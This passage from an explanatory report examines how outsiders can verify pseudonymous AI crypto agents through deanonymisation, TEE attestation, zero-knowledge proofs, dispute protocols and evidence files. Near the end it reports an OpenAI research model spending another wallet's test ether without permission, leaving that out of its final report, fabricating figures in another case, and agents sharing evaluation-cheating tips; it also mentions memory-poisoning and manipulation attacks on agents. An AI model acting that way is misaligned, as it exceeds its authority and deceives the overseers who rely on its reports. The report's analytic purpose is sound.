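A second, larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised the posts, a search picked the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose the best candidate and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers set the confidence threshold high enough that 99 per cent of the reported matches were correct, the system found 45.1 per cent of the true matches. An adaptation of an older method for identifying people from their film ratings found 0.1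 per cent.

The system matched far fewer users when their accounts revealed little. Using only the films that Reddit users had discussed in two sets of forums, it matched 2.8 per cent of users at 99 per cent precision. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users with one film in common between the two sets and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. A creator who posts every day for two years is therefore likely to be easier to identify than one who published a single announcement.

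Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were probably easier to find than average, since people who link to their own LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that it named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, but could not fully verify this. But the models they used, such as GPT-5.2, already have stronger successors, so an investigator today might do better.

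The paper did not test cryptocurrency wallets, although the headline of Protos' article, *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media*, suggests that it did. The article itself says that the researchers linked Reddit, Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles. To identify a wallet's owner this way, an investigator needs writing connected to the wallet. Creators of agents often supply that connection by announcing the agent's address under their pseudonym. An investigator could then trace the agent to quill and quill to a named person, but this would not reveal the other wallets that quill has never mentioned.

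Precision would probably also be lower outside the laboratory, because every person in the matching tests described here had a true match in the pool. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 pseudonymous creators, of whom only 200 have a profile to find. If the system finds 45 per cent of those 200, it makes 90 correct identifications. If it also names an innocent person for 3 per cent of the other 800, it makes 24 false identifications, and its precision is 79 per cent. An injured buyer could treat such a guess as a lead and look for confirmation, but a crowd of angry token holders might not check it.

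## How can outsiders verify which program is running and who holds its keys?

To know whether quill can still redirect Magpie, a buyer needs evidence about the program and its keys, which quill's real name would not provide. In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project that works with TEEs, tried to provide such evidence for their own agent, tee_hee_he. They did this because developers who hold an agent's passwords cannot prove that they are leaving it alone, and followers cannot detect when the developers change what it does. Promising to forget the passwords doesn't help, because people cannot forget on purpose.

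For example, even if Ayrey passed on Truth Terminal's output faithfully, nobody else could confirm that he had. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

### How tee_hee_he got its own passwords

The agent posted on X every 30 minutes and had an Ethereum wallet. Its developers put the surrounding software, the memory and the credentials in a TEE that used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The wallet was easy to secure because the program generated a new private key inside the TEE and never sent it out.

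The X account was harder, because the developers already knew its password. They handed it over in stages:

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery address. The program checked that no recovery option existed and changed the password to one it had generated.
2. Using a browser inside the TEE, the program logged in to X and changed that password too. It linked the account to the sealed email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
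3. The program obtained an access token from X, so that it could post and read messages without the browser.

Each change removed a way to regain access to the account. For example, a developer with an old session still open could otherwise have kept posting without a password. Right after the password reset, the program had the hardware sign a statement containing the account's name.

Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials in a log that the developers could read, so that they could recover the account or give it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited the agent's exclusive control to a week. A copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms lists a "technically irreversible" transfer of control among the core requirements for autonomy, and the experiment did not meet that requirement. The signature on the first day's statement would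 still be valid on the eighth day, when people could have the password again. A follower would have needed to read the source code to know that the credentials were due to be released.

The developers also acknowledged that they could switch off the one machine that ran the agent, and that they relied on OpenRouter to pass the agent's questions to the right language model and return the real answers. Followers also had to trust X and the email provider, though the developers did not list this as a limitation. A TEE cannot stop X's staff from taking over an account or an email provider's staff from reading a password-reset message.

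According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, somebody issued a token called $TEE about half an hour after the announcement, and it reached a fully diluted valuation of $45 million. The developers published the code about two and a half hours after the token appeared, so the earliest buyers could not have checked it. Nous Research wrote that the experiment was not connected to any token. Phala adds that the attestation makes this easy to verify, which is an overstatement. A reader of the attested code could confirm that the program did not issue the token, but not whether a stranger or one of the developers controlled the address that did.

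### Remote attestation from source code to signature

Remote attestation lets an outsider check whether a program running on a distant machine matches its published source code. The check takes several steps, and each step proves something different and requires trusting a different party.

The creator first publishes the source code. Readers can check whether the program would ever reveal its private key, whether it takes instructions from an outside file, and whether it has a timed release. Most buyers cannot read code, so they have to trust someone who can. Publishing the code does not show that the program is running anywhere.

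Computers run a compiled version of the source, so readers next have to check that the compiled file came from that source. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Many builds are not, because the tools insert dates, folder names and other details that vary between machines. With a reproducible build, a reader can compile the source and check that the result has the same hash as the creator's file. If the hashes match, the reader only has to trust the tools used to compile it. Without a reproducible build, the reader has to trust whoever made the file or examine the compiled file directly, which is much harder.

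tee_hee_he was weak at this step. Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the code and reproduce the hash. But Phala, which supplied the software for running the agent's virtual machine, admitted that the operating system was not yet fully reproducible, and encouraged developers to make reproducible application packages in future.

When the virtual machine starts, the TEE records hashes of what it loads. Some of the records are logs to which software can add entries but from which it cannot remove any. If $r_{i-1}$ is the log's current value and $m_i$ is the hash of the next item, the new value is

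$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means that one value follows the other. Changing, omitting or reordering any item changes the final value. Phala gives instructions for repeating this calculation for tee_hee_he with three entries: the rest of the operating system, a configuration file naming the application, and a certificate. The result matched the value the hardware had signed. This proves what the machine loaded, provided that the processor works as designed and the operating system, which records the later entries, does so honestly. The checker therefore has to inspect the operating system as well as the agent.

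The developers could not publish the configuration file because it also contained passwords for outside services. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The proof showed that the hidden file had the recorded hash and named the right application. It did not reveal the file's other settings, so readers had to trust that none of them significantly changed the agent's behaviour.

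The processor then signs the recorded hashes together with a short piece of data that the program supplies. Engineers call the signed result a quote:

$$q = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}(r, d).$$

Here $k$ is the hardware's signing key, $r$ is the recorded hashes, and $d$ is the program's data. If the program generates a private key and puts the matching public key in $d$, a checker can compute the wallet's address from $d$ and look up its balance on the ledger. The quote ties that address to the program, but it proves that nobody else has the private key only if the program's code never releases the key. tee_hee_he put its X username in $d$, and its code requested the quote containing it only after the password reset.

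Finally, the checker verifies the signature through a chain of certificates leading to the manufacturer's public key, and looks at whether the machine's low-level software is up to date. This shows that a genuine processor signed the quote, provided the manufacturer can be trusted. Allen and colleagues point out that the protocol would not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. Such collusion is probably a remote risk for an agent that holds $300,000, but a greater one for an agent that pays dissidents.

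A smart contract can do the last check by itself, but it is expensive. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Verifying a quote from Intel's hardware takes 4 to 5 million gas, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by someone who works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. That is about 190 to 240 times the 21,000 gas an ordinary transfer of ether costs.

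A buyer who followed all these steps for Magpie could confirm that quill had never seen the private key. The buyer would also learn from the source code that Magpie reads its prompt from a file outside the sealed program, and could then ask who edits that file. Checking the signature alone would reveal neither fact, because a program that emailed its private key to quill could also get a valid quote.

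### What a valid attestation leaves open

The attested program may be able to replace itself. Suppose Magpie's program accepts any new version that carries quill's signature and passes its private key on to it. The original version passes every check. A month later, quill signs a version that prints the private key. Its hash is different, but only someone who asks for a new quote will notice, and quill may already have emptied the wallet. Readers of the source therefore need to find out who can approve an update, and whether updates are delayed long enough for people to object or leave. A program with no update path avoids this danger but can't be repaired.

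A quote also describes the machine at only one moment. To find out what is running now, a checker can send the machine a new random number and ask for a quote that includes it, which an older quote could not. Chutes, a company that sells AI computing, says it does this with its own servers. According to the company, it compares each quote with a known good configuration and releases the key to the server's encrypted disk only if the two match. A server that fails the check therefore can't unlock its disk, even if no one reads the result.

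The language model often runs outside the TEE, as it did for tee_hee_he. The quote then shows which program sent the prompt but not which model produced the reply. A dishonest intermediary could substitute a cheaper model or write the reply itself, and the attested program would act on it. Developers now have less excuse for this gap. Allen and colleagues report that using Nvidia's protected graphics processors adds less than 7 per cent to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model, and close to nothing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Several companies sell access to models run this way, but the gap remains for any agent that depends on a commercial model whose provider does not offer this protection.

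Attestation also doesn't make an agent's inputs trustworthy or show that a faithfully executed program will behave well. The program still has to read messages, prices and news from outside. A developer with no password can write to the agent from a second account, as anyone can, and attackers misled a Spore.fun agent about its own token without needing access to its TEE.

TEEs encrypt what they save to disk, so the host can't read it, but the host may be able to shut the program down and restart it from an older copy. Suppose Magpie may spend $500 a day and keeps the running total on disk. If quill restores the morning's copy each time Magpie reaches the limit, the total goes back to zero. One remedy is to keep the count somewhere the host can't reset it. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an experiment in which Teleport's program could use a person's X credentials for a single post. A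 smart contract counted the uses, so restoring an old copy of the program would not have allowed a second post. Magpie could enforce its spending limit by adding up the day's payments on the ledger.

A copy of an Ethereum private key made before the program started will keep working, because nobody can change the key of an existing address the way tee_hee_he could replace an old password. If quill generated the key on a laptop and then loaded it into the TEE, the quote would look the same as if the program had generated it, and a reader could tell the difference only from the source code. Checkers therefore must confirm that the money is at an address created inside the TEE.

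Running the agent on several machines protects it from the failure of any one of them but makes its private key less safe. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, if five independent operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to notice that another's output differs. But if all five machines contain the same private key, a thief can steal it by breaking into any one of them.

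### When the operator owns the machine

Phala claimed in 2024 that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with tee_hee_he. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD TEEs, and in some cases forge attestations that passed the standard checks. SecurityWeek reports that both manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access.

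These attacks matter most when the operator has physical access to the machine. If quill rents a machine in a large company's data centre, the company's guards and locks keep quill away from it and protect the key, though the buyer then has to trust the company. If quill owns the machine and keeps it at home, quill can work on it unseen for as long as necessary. The quote meant to prove that quill has no access then comes from a machine quill can tamper with. Attestation on its own therefore gives weak evidence about an anonymous operator with a private server, whose claims most need checking.

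An ordinary quote does not reveal where the machine is. According to the post, its author could run the startup software Google publishes for its protected virtual machines in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Intel advises anyone relying on these platforms to understand how well the owners physically protect them, and notes that owners can show which platforms they control.

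Several groups are therefore trying to attach to the quote a second statement that identifies who has custody of the hardware. Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum infrastructure, has designed a protocol that combines the chip manufacturer's assurance with one from the data centre's operator. Intel has published a standard for this, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but according to the forum post the tools for using it had not yet shipped. The post adds that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services already provide such a signed statement, although Amazon's system does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's do. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses check that a machine is under a known provider's control, which is slow because they have to check each processor separately.

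One reader of the post asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and people should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that those companies can currently supply secure custody, but that governments could still compel them to cooperate. According to the post, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so. An outsider who wants proof that an anonymous creator doesn't control an agent therefore has to rely on a named company. That company can also answer questions and switch off the machine, so an agent with good evidence that its creator doesn't control it is probably quite dependent on its host.

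### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answer

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware, at least for showing which model produced an answer. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set. If $W$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output, running the model means computing $y = f(W, x)$. The party that runs the model first publishes a commitment $c$, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer it then publishes a proof that

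$$\text{some } W \text{ satisfies } \mathrm{Com}(W) = c \ \text{ and } \ f(W, x) = y,$$

where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the function that produces the commitment. Anyone can check the proof against $c$, $x$ and $y$ without having the weights. If the provider secretly switches to a cheaper model, it can't produce a valid proof. A variant keeps the input secret as well.

The checker still has to know which model the commitment $c$ refers to. If the model is openly downloadable, the checker can compute $c$ from the public file. For a secret model, the checker learns only that the same weights produced every answer, and has to take the provider's word for which model it is. The proof also doesn't show that the input is genuine. If someone invented a customer's message, the model's response to it can still have a valid proof.

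Proving that a model produced a given output takes much more computation than running the model. Earlier systems handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. *Toward Web 4.0* identifies zkLLM as the first system able to produce such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and found that creating the proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, creating a proof for a model the size of Truth Terminal's would take about 65 minutes.

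Other estimates are far higher. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, cites an extrapolation from zkLLM's figures for the 13-billion-parameter model, which gives about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The difference is large mostly because a model writes one token at a time, and the extrapolation counts the full time for every token. But a commitment to unchanging weights can be reused for many answers, and a model can process a finished text in one pass, recalculating its prediction at every position. A well-designed system could probably prove a short answer in minutes or hours. That would still be too slow for a conversation, but it might be acceptable for a large payment that can wait until the next day.

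Adding processors does not solve the problem. *zkComposer* (2026) tested another system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Using more than 16 parallel threads did not make the proof faster, because the processors were waiting for data from memory. The paper proposes breaking up the single large proof that existing systems construct. Most proof systems also round a model's numbers to make them easier to handle, so the version of the model used in the proof may give a slightly different answer from the ordinary version, as Allen and colleagues note. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the method as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold it.

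Proving which model is running is already practical for very small models. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent with a neural network of 416 weights, all calculated from its private key. At every step, the agent had to prove to a smart contract that it was still using the weights it had committed to at the start. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and the contract rejected Suzuki's attempts to substitute other weights. A network this small cannot hold a conversation or judge digital art.

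Suzuki acknowledges that whoever runs the agent's host machine can still stop or seize it. More generally, whoever constructs an ordinary zero-knowledge proof must have the secret data, so the proof cannot show that nobody has seen it. Nous Research therefore argues that only hardware can give a program exclusive ownership of an account. For money, however, a smart contract can hold the funds itself and release them only on receiving a valid proof, so there is no private key to steal. Allen and colleagues describe a similar demonstration, in which a model decides whether to authorise a payment and software records a fingerprint of the proof on the ledger. An agent could perhaps use a large model to suggest payments and a small, provable one to approve them, though the approval would only be as good as the small model's judgement.

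### Running the model again

If the weights and the input are public, anyone can check an answer by running the model again. Doing this for every answer would at least double the cost, so some designs do it only when somebody objects. The party that runs the model puts down a deposit and publishes its answer. The answer becomes final after a waiting period unless a challenger, who also risks a deposit, publishes a different one.

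A smart contract can settle a dispute over a model's output without running the whole model, which would be too expensive. Allen and colleagues describe how both parties commit to the state of the computer's memory after every step. Each party then gives the contract its state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains. It runs that step itself, and the party that was wrong loses its deposit. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$.

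This method needs no special hardware or computationally heavy proof, but it requires at least one honest watcher with the model, the input and enough computing power. The watcher may not have access to inputs such as customers' private messages. If cheating is rare, watching earns very little, so people may stop doing it. The smart contract also has to hold the agent's payment until the waiting period ends, because winning a dispute does not bring back money that has already been sent.

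Language models pose a further difficulty, because two computers can run the same model correctly and get different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition matters. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the type of processor and its software. The difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the model produces and then the rest of the answer.

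Allen and colleagues discuss two main remedies. One makes every machine do the calculations in the same order, which may slow some of them down. The other accepts differences in results within limits that researchers have measured in advance, and sends larger ones to a dispute process. If a model is designed to pick words at random, the parties can agree on the random numbers beforehand. Dispute systems already protect ordinary transactions on the networks Arbitrum and Optimism, but according to the survey, these systems' method of tracking memory is too slow for AI models. Several replacements are under development.

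Statistical proofs, a newer type of check, avoid the waiting period and most of the computation. The party that runs the model commits to all its intermediate calculations, and a checker verifies only one randomly chosen path from the output back to the input. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, the check took 12.44 milliseconds, and each proof was about 3.4 megabytes. According to Allen and colleagues, the method gives strong guarantees against a provider that runs a different model from the one it advertised. It does not yet reliably catch a provider that fabricates the intermediate calculations. It might therefore deter an intermediary from using a cheaper model to save money, but not stop a thief who writes the agent's replies by hand.

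### The methods compared

| Method | What it proves | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The compiled program comes from the published source; not that anyone is running it | Whoever reads the source; the compiling tools | The creator's preparation time | Available, but often incomplete |
| Remote attestation | Which program a TEE loaded, and which public key that program supplied | Chip manufacturer; whoever has physical custody; readers of the source | Under 7% extra running time for an 8-billion-parameter model; 4–5 million gas to check an Intel quote on Ethereum | In commercial use |
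| Attestation with a custody statement | The same, and who controls the machine | The same, with a named host vouching for custody | Little extra computing, but fewer hosts to choose from | Offered by some large clouds; Intel's standard lacked tools when last reviewed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights produced this output from this input; not who holds a key | The cryptography and its software; whoever identifies the weights | About 6 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and under 15 for 13 billion, per pass | Research for large models; demonstrations for small ones |
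| Challenge and re-execution | Nobody successfully disputed the answer in time | At least one honest, well-equipped challenger | Deposits, a waiting period and a second run for each check | In use for ordinary blockchain transactions; in development for AI models |
| Statistical proof | The provider probably did not substitute a different model | The provider not to fabricate intermediate calculations | Milliseconds, and about 3.4 megabytes per proof | Research |

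## How can outsiders judge whether the system behaves as its creator says?

A valid attestation or proof shows outsiders that a particular program ran, but not whether that program does what its creator promised. Allen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. A passenger wants the car to stop at stop signs, and someone writes a program that turns sensor readings into a command to stop. A TEE can certify that the output came from this program and these readings. If the program fails to recognise a sign covered in snow, the car drives on and the certificate is still valid.

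The gap is wider for AI agents because part of the program is a prompt in ordinary English. Two competent people could read "Support emerging artists" and disagree about whether a purchase follows that instruction, and no certificate can settle who is right. The evidence an outsider needs therefore depends on exactly what the creator has claimed.

### Four kinds of claim

Most claims about these agents concern fixed spending rules, the absence of human steering, a stated purpose, or safe conduct under attack.

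A fixed spending limit is the easiest claim to check. If quill says that Magpie never spends more than $500 a day, the best support is a smart contract that holds the money, blocks any payment that would exceed the limit, and has no admin key. A single day with $501 of payments would disprove the claim, and anyone could find it on the ledger.

Rules can be more detailed than a daily cap. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a machine-readable permission document developed by his own company, MolTrust. His example lets a shopping agent place orders but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages. It allows at most 250,000 in the stablecoin USDC per transaction and 20 actions an hour, only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. in Zurich, and expires after three months. Software compares each proposed action with the document and signs a verdict that anyone can recompute. But a verdict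 of "deny" does not block the payment, because whoever relies on the system decides whether to act on it. Readers also have to work out how much the rules permit in total, which in this example is 5 million dollars an hour (20 payments of 250,000 USDC).

"Magpie decides" is a claim that no human steers the agent, which can mean either that quill *cannot* steer it or that quill *does not*. Attestation can support the claim that quill cannot steer if the program has a sealed prompt, no update path and passwords that only the program can access. Any working private route to the agent disproves that claim, such as an editable prompt file or a dashboard like aixbt's, even if the creator has never used it. The claim that quill does not steer concerns conduct over months, so outsiders need complete logs of what reached the agent and from whom, and a single instruction sent by a private route is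 enough to disprove it.

A stated purpose is much harder to refute, since a creator can say that almost any single purchase supports emerging artists. Outsiders could mix Magpie's purchases with other works at similar prices and ask gallery owners to rate them all without telling them which are which. A creator can also make the claim testable by announcing beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose quill had promised that no artist would receive more than 5 per cent of the $300,000. Quill's secret address would have reached that limit, $15,000, after 30 days at $500 a day. To take all the money without visibly breaking the promise, quill would have needed 20 addresses and 20 plausible artists.

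A creator who claims that an agent behaves safely under attack needs to support the claim with tests by people who tried hard to make it misbehave. The results should state which version they attacked, how many attempts they made and what access they had. A single successful attack on the current version refutes the claim. An attack can also extend over more than one conversation. Researchers have found that agents built on ElizaOS made unauthorised payments because their memory had been corrupted. Allen and colleagues argue that defences built around a model's inputs and outputs will be inadequate as agents gain more access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system must provide protection. If they are right, a test in which a spending contract blocked a theft is better evidence than one in which the model refused to carry it out.

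### What 300 clean payments prove

Instead of these kinds of evidence, creators may offer a track record, such as 300 payments with no known rule violations. Statistics can put a limit on how much such a record proves.

Suppose every payment has the same probability $p$ of being a violation, and that one payment has no effect on the next. The chance of $n$ clean payments in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

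$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean payments, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. An agent that breaks its rules in 1 per cent of payments would have a 4.9 per cent chance of making 300 clean payments in a row. At ten payments a day, that agent would break its rules once every ten days on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean payments.

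This conclusion depends on assumptions that AI agents rarely satisfy. One is that all the payments came from the same system. If the model provider replaced the model after payment 240, only the last 60 payments are evidence about the current one, and the bound rises to about 5 per cent. Editing the prompt has the same effect. An agent's memory also changes every day, so strictly speaking no two payments come from the same system, though most of these changes probably make little difference.

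The payments also have to be alike. Suppose 297 of the 300 were for less than $50 and three were for more than $10,000. Anyone worried about large losses can rely only on the three large ones, which are compatible with a violation rate of up to 63 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the short one is too rough for so few cases.) Lobstar Wilde's loss came from a single oversized transfer. A creator who plans to steal the money also has a reason to let the system handle small payments properly until the balance is worth taking.

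The assumption of a constant rate fails for hostile messages, because attackers learn from their failures and can repeat whatever works. A record of 300 ordinary purchases may also contain no attacks, in which case it is not evidence of how the system handles them. Freysa had refused about 480 attempts to obtain its prize when somebody succeeded and took the whole pool. Just before that, the formula would have given a bound of about 0.6 per cent. One success in roughly 480 attempts is consistent with that bound, but a low rate gives little protection when strangers can keep trying and need to succeed only once.

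"No violation" usually means that nobody noticed one. If outsiders would recognise a violation with probability $d$, the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{nd}.$$

If outsiders would recognise only one violation in ten, 300 apparently clean payments are still consistent with a true violation rate of 10 per cent. They would not notice Quill buying from an address that Quill secretly owns, so even a list of a thousand purchases would put no upper limit on how often this happens.

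An anonymous creator can also obtain a good record by launching many agents under different names and advertising only the lucky one. If 30 agents each break their rules on 1 per cent of payments, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one completes its first 300 payments cleanly. The creator can then abandon the other 29. To prevent this, buyers should count payments only from a date that the creator announced in advance.

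### How to detect a human behind the agent

Response times offer a first clue that a person is doing an agent's work. Suppose a person needs three minutes to complete a purchase. If a tester sends 50 requests at once, while the creator is likely to be asleep, one person working alone would take two and a half hours to finish them, while a program could finish in minutes. The test works poorly on a mixed system, where a model handles routine purchases and a person steps in only when a lot of money is involved, because small test purchases would never reach that person.

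Writing style is a worse guide to who is posting. The buyers of GOAT took a typo as a sign that a human was posting, but language models can produce typos because they learn from text that contains them. A person can also ask a model to write in the agent's voice.

If the model is openly downloadable and the creator publishes the prompt, memory and random numbers used to generate a reply, a checker can run the model again and see whether it gives the same reply. A sentence that a person typed would very probably fail this test. The creator might still choose among several genuine replies, as Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. To prevent this, the creator can commit to the random numbers before each question arrives, so that a given prompt and memory can produce only one reply. Somebody still has to check that the prompt and memory were the agent's usual ones.

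The American shopping app Nate is a useful contrast because its founder was never anonymous. Albert Saniger started the company in about 2018, raised more than $40 million, and said its AI could complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. Prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly completed the orders. A parallel civil complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges that he told one investor the rate was above 90 per cent.

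Saniger denies these allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he entered his plea in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The plea is the latest publicly reported step in the case. Although his name was known, the SEC had still not served him with its complaint in July 2025, three months after the charges, according to a note by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

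If the allegations are true, investors asked about the human work before investing but failed to detect it from outside. The prosecutors' account relies heavily on inside information. Saniger allegedly restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the figure secret and called it a trade secret. An insider also gave evidence in a case closer to cryptocurrency agents. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury found Japheth Dillman had deceived investors by claiming that an automatic trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement.

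Faked automation is easier to keep up on a small scale. A company that fakes it on a large scale needs staff, who can become witnesses, while a pseudonymous creator who personally approves one art purchase a day needs no call centre and may need no colleagues. When such a deception fails, investigators may find nobody to interview.

It would also help if creators disclosed how often humans are involved, not only whether they are. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, whose product took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but the SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders required human intervention (Holland & Knight, 2025). An honest creator could publish the share of actions in which a person took part, with a separate figure for large payments.

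### What a developer's logs add to a ledger entry

Logs can reveal misconduct that looks ordinary on the ledger. OpenAI published an example in October 2026. On 26 June, during training, an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a prototype for cryptocurrency trading. The task included deploying smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose ether has no market value. Deployment still requires a fee in test ether, and OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) adds that the model had no permission to spend from any wallets it might find.

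The model first tried to get free test ether and failed. It then wrote a script that used recovery phrases, the lists of words from which wallet software calculates private keys. Developers often use the same well-known phrases for testing, so anybody can calculate those keys. The script checked the balances of 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether. The model signed the deployment with that address's private key, so the fee came from someone else's wallet.

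This would look like a routine deployment on the ledger. The search would not appear there, because reading a balance does not create a transaction.

OpenAI's logs supplied the missing parts, including the task's terms, the script, and the reasoning the model wrote before it signed. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the line "But using public known key/funds ethically?" from that reasoning. The model then described the funds as "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and approved the plan. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own judgment about harm instead of the account holder's permission. Without these records, an investigator might have blamed a careless engineer who loaded the wrong key.

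The model's final report to its user described the work as complete but left out whose money had paid for it. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* mentions another case that OpenAI disclosed, in which a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up figures it could not retrieve. An agent's summary of its own conduct is therefore poor evidence, and outsiders need the record of its actions. The script and the signature are also firmer evidence than the model's written reasoning, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

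OpenAI had these logs from the start but discovered the incident only on 25 September, 91 days later, after expanding its monitoring. The published report also withholds the amount, the wallet address and the recovery phrase, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI has good reasons to withhold these details. The phrase, for example, would let anyone spend whatever is left. But without the address, outsiders cannot find the transaction and compare it with OpenAI's account, so they have to trust the company's description of its own model's misconduct. Because the company has an interest in looking competent, an embarrassing disclosure is somewhat more believable, but outsiders can be less sure that it is complete.

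A spending cap on the model's own wallet would have made no difference, because the model had no funded wallet of its own and found another. Creators who advertise fixed spending rules should say whether the rules cover every key the agent might obtain or only the published address. If they cover only the published address, the agent's access to the internet and to tools that can sign transactions matters as much as the cap.

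### A minimum evidence file

A creator who wants outsiders to believe any of the four kinds of claim should publish a file with at least seven items, most of which an anonymous creator can supply.

| Item | What it should contain | What a creator can supply without being named |
|---|---|---|
| Control disclosure | Who holds each point of control, from private key to recovery email, and the date of every change | A signed list, but no proof that it is complete |
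| Code and prompt history | Every version, with its hash on the ledger and the time it went into use | All of it |
| Attestation | Current quotes, the source code they refer to, and who has custody of the machine | The quotes and code; a named host has to vouch for custody |
| Action logs | Inputs, model version, replies, tool calls and human interventions, matched to payments | All of it, after removing other people's private messages |
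| Independent tests | Version, access, number of attempts, failures, and who paid | Full access for testers, who should themselves be named |
| Incident reports | What happened, when somebody noticed, what it cost and what has changed | All of it, under a lasting pseudonym |
| Creator's token holdings | Addresses, amounts, sales and any lock-up dates | Proof of control over listed addresses, but not that there are no others |

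A creator's disclosures about control and token holdings lose the most credibility when the creator is anonymous. An anonymous creator can sign a message to prove control of a listed address, but no signature can prove that the signer has no other address. Named creators can hide wallets too, but they risk more by lying about it.

Outsiders can check the action logs for gaps by matching them to the ledger. If the agent's address made 300 payments and the logs cover only 297, the creator still has to explain the other three. Logs are also more credible when someone else has signed them. In Kroehl's system, both parties to an interaction sign a record of it, and the software then puts a fingerprint of the records on a blockchain, so neither party can change the record later without detection. This works only if the two parties are different people. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation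 still runs the system's registry.

Checking records against the ledger would not have exposed the 362 balance checks in OpenAI's case, because they involved no payment. The program that records such actions should run where neither the agent nor its creator can edit the record, for example inside the same TEE, and should publish a hash of the log every hour. The creator could still withhold unfavorable parts of the log but could not replace them with a more favorable version.

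If the prompt, code and model are public, independent testers can run a copy and send it 3,000 hostile messages without risking the agent's real money. Thieves can do the same, and an attack that works on the copy will probably work on the original. A sensible compromise is to give named testers access before launch and publish the code once the creator has fixed the problems they find. The testers have to be named because otherwise the creator could invent them, as owners can invent reviewers in ERC-8004's registry.

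Creators also need to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Even large companies lack an agreed rule. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI responded that the industry has no standard for disclosing such unintended behaviour, and did not say when it had learned of the episode. A small creator could commit to reporting any payment outside the stated limits, any human override and any loss of a password or key, with the dates each event happened and was discovered.

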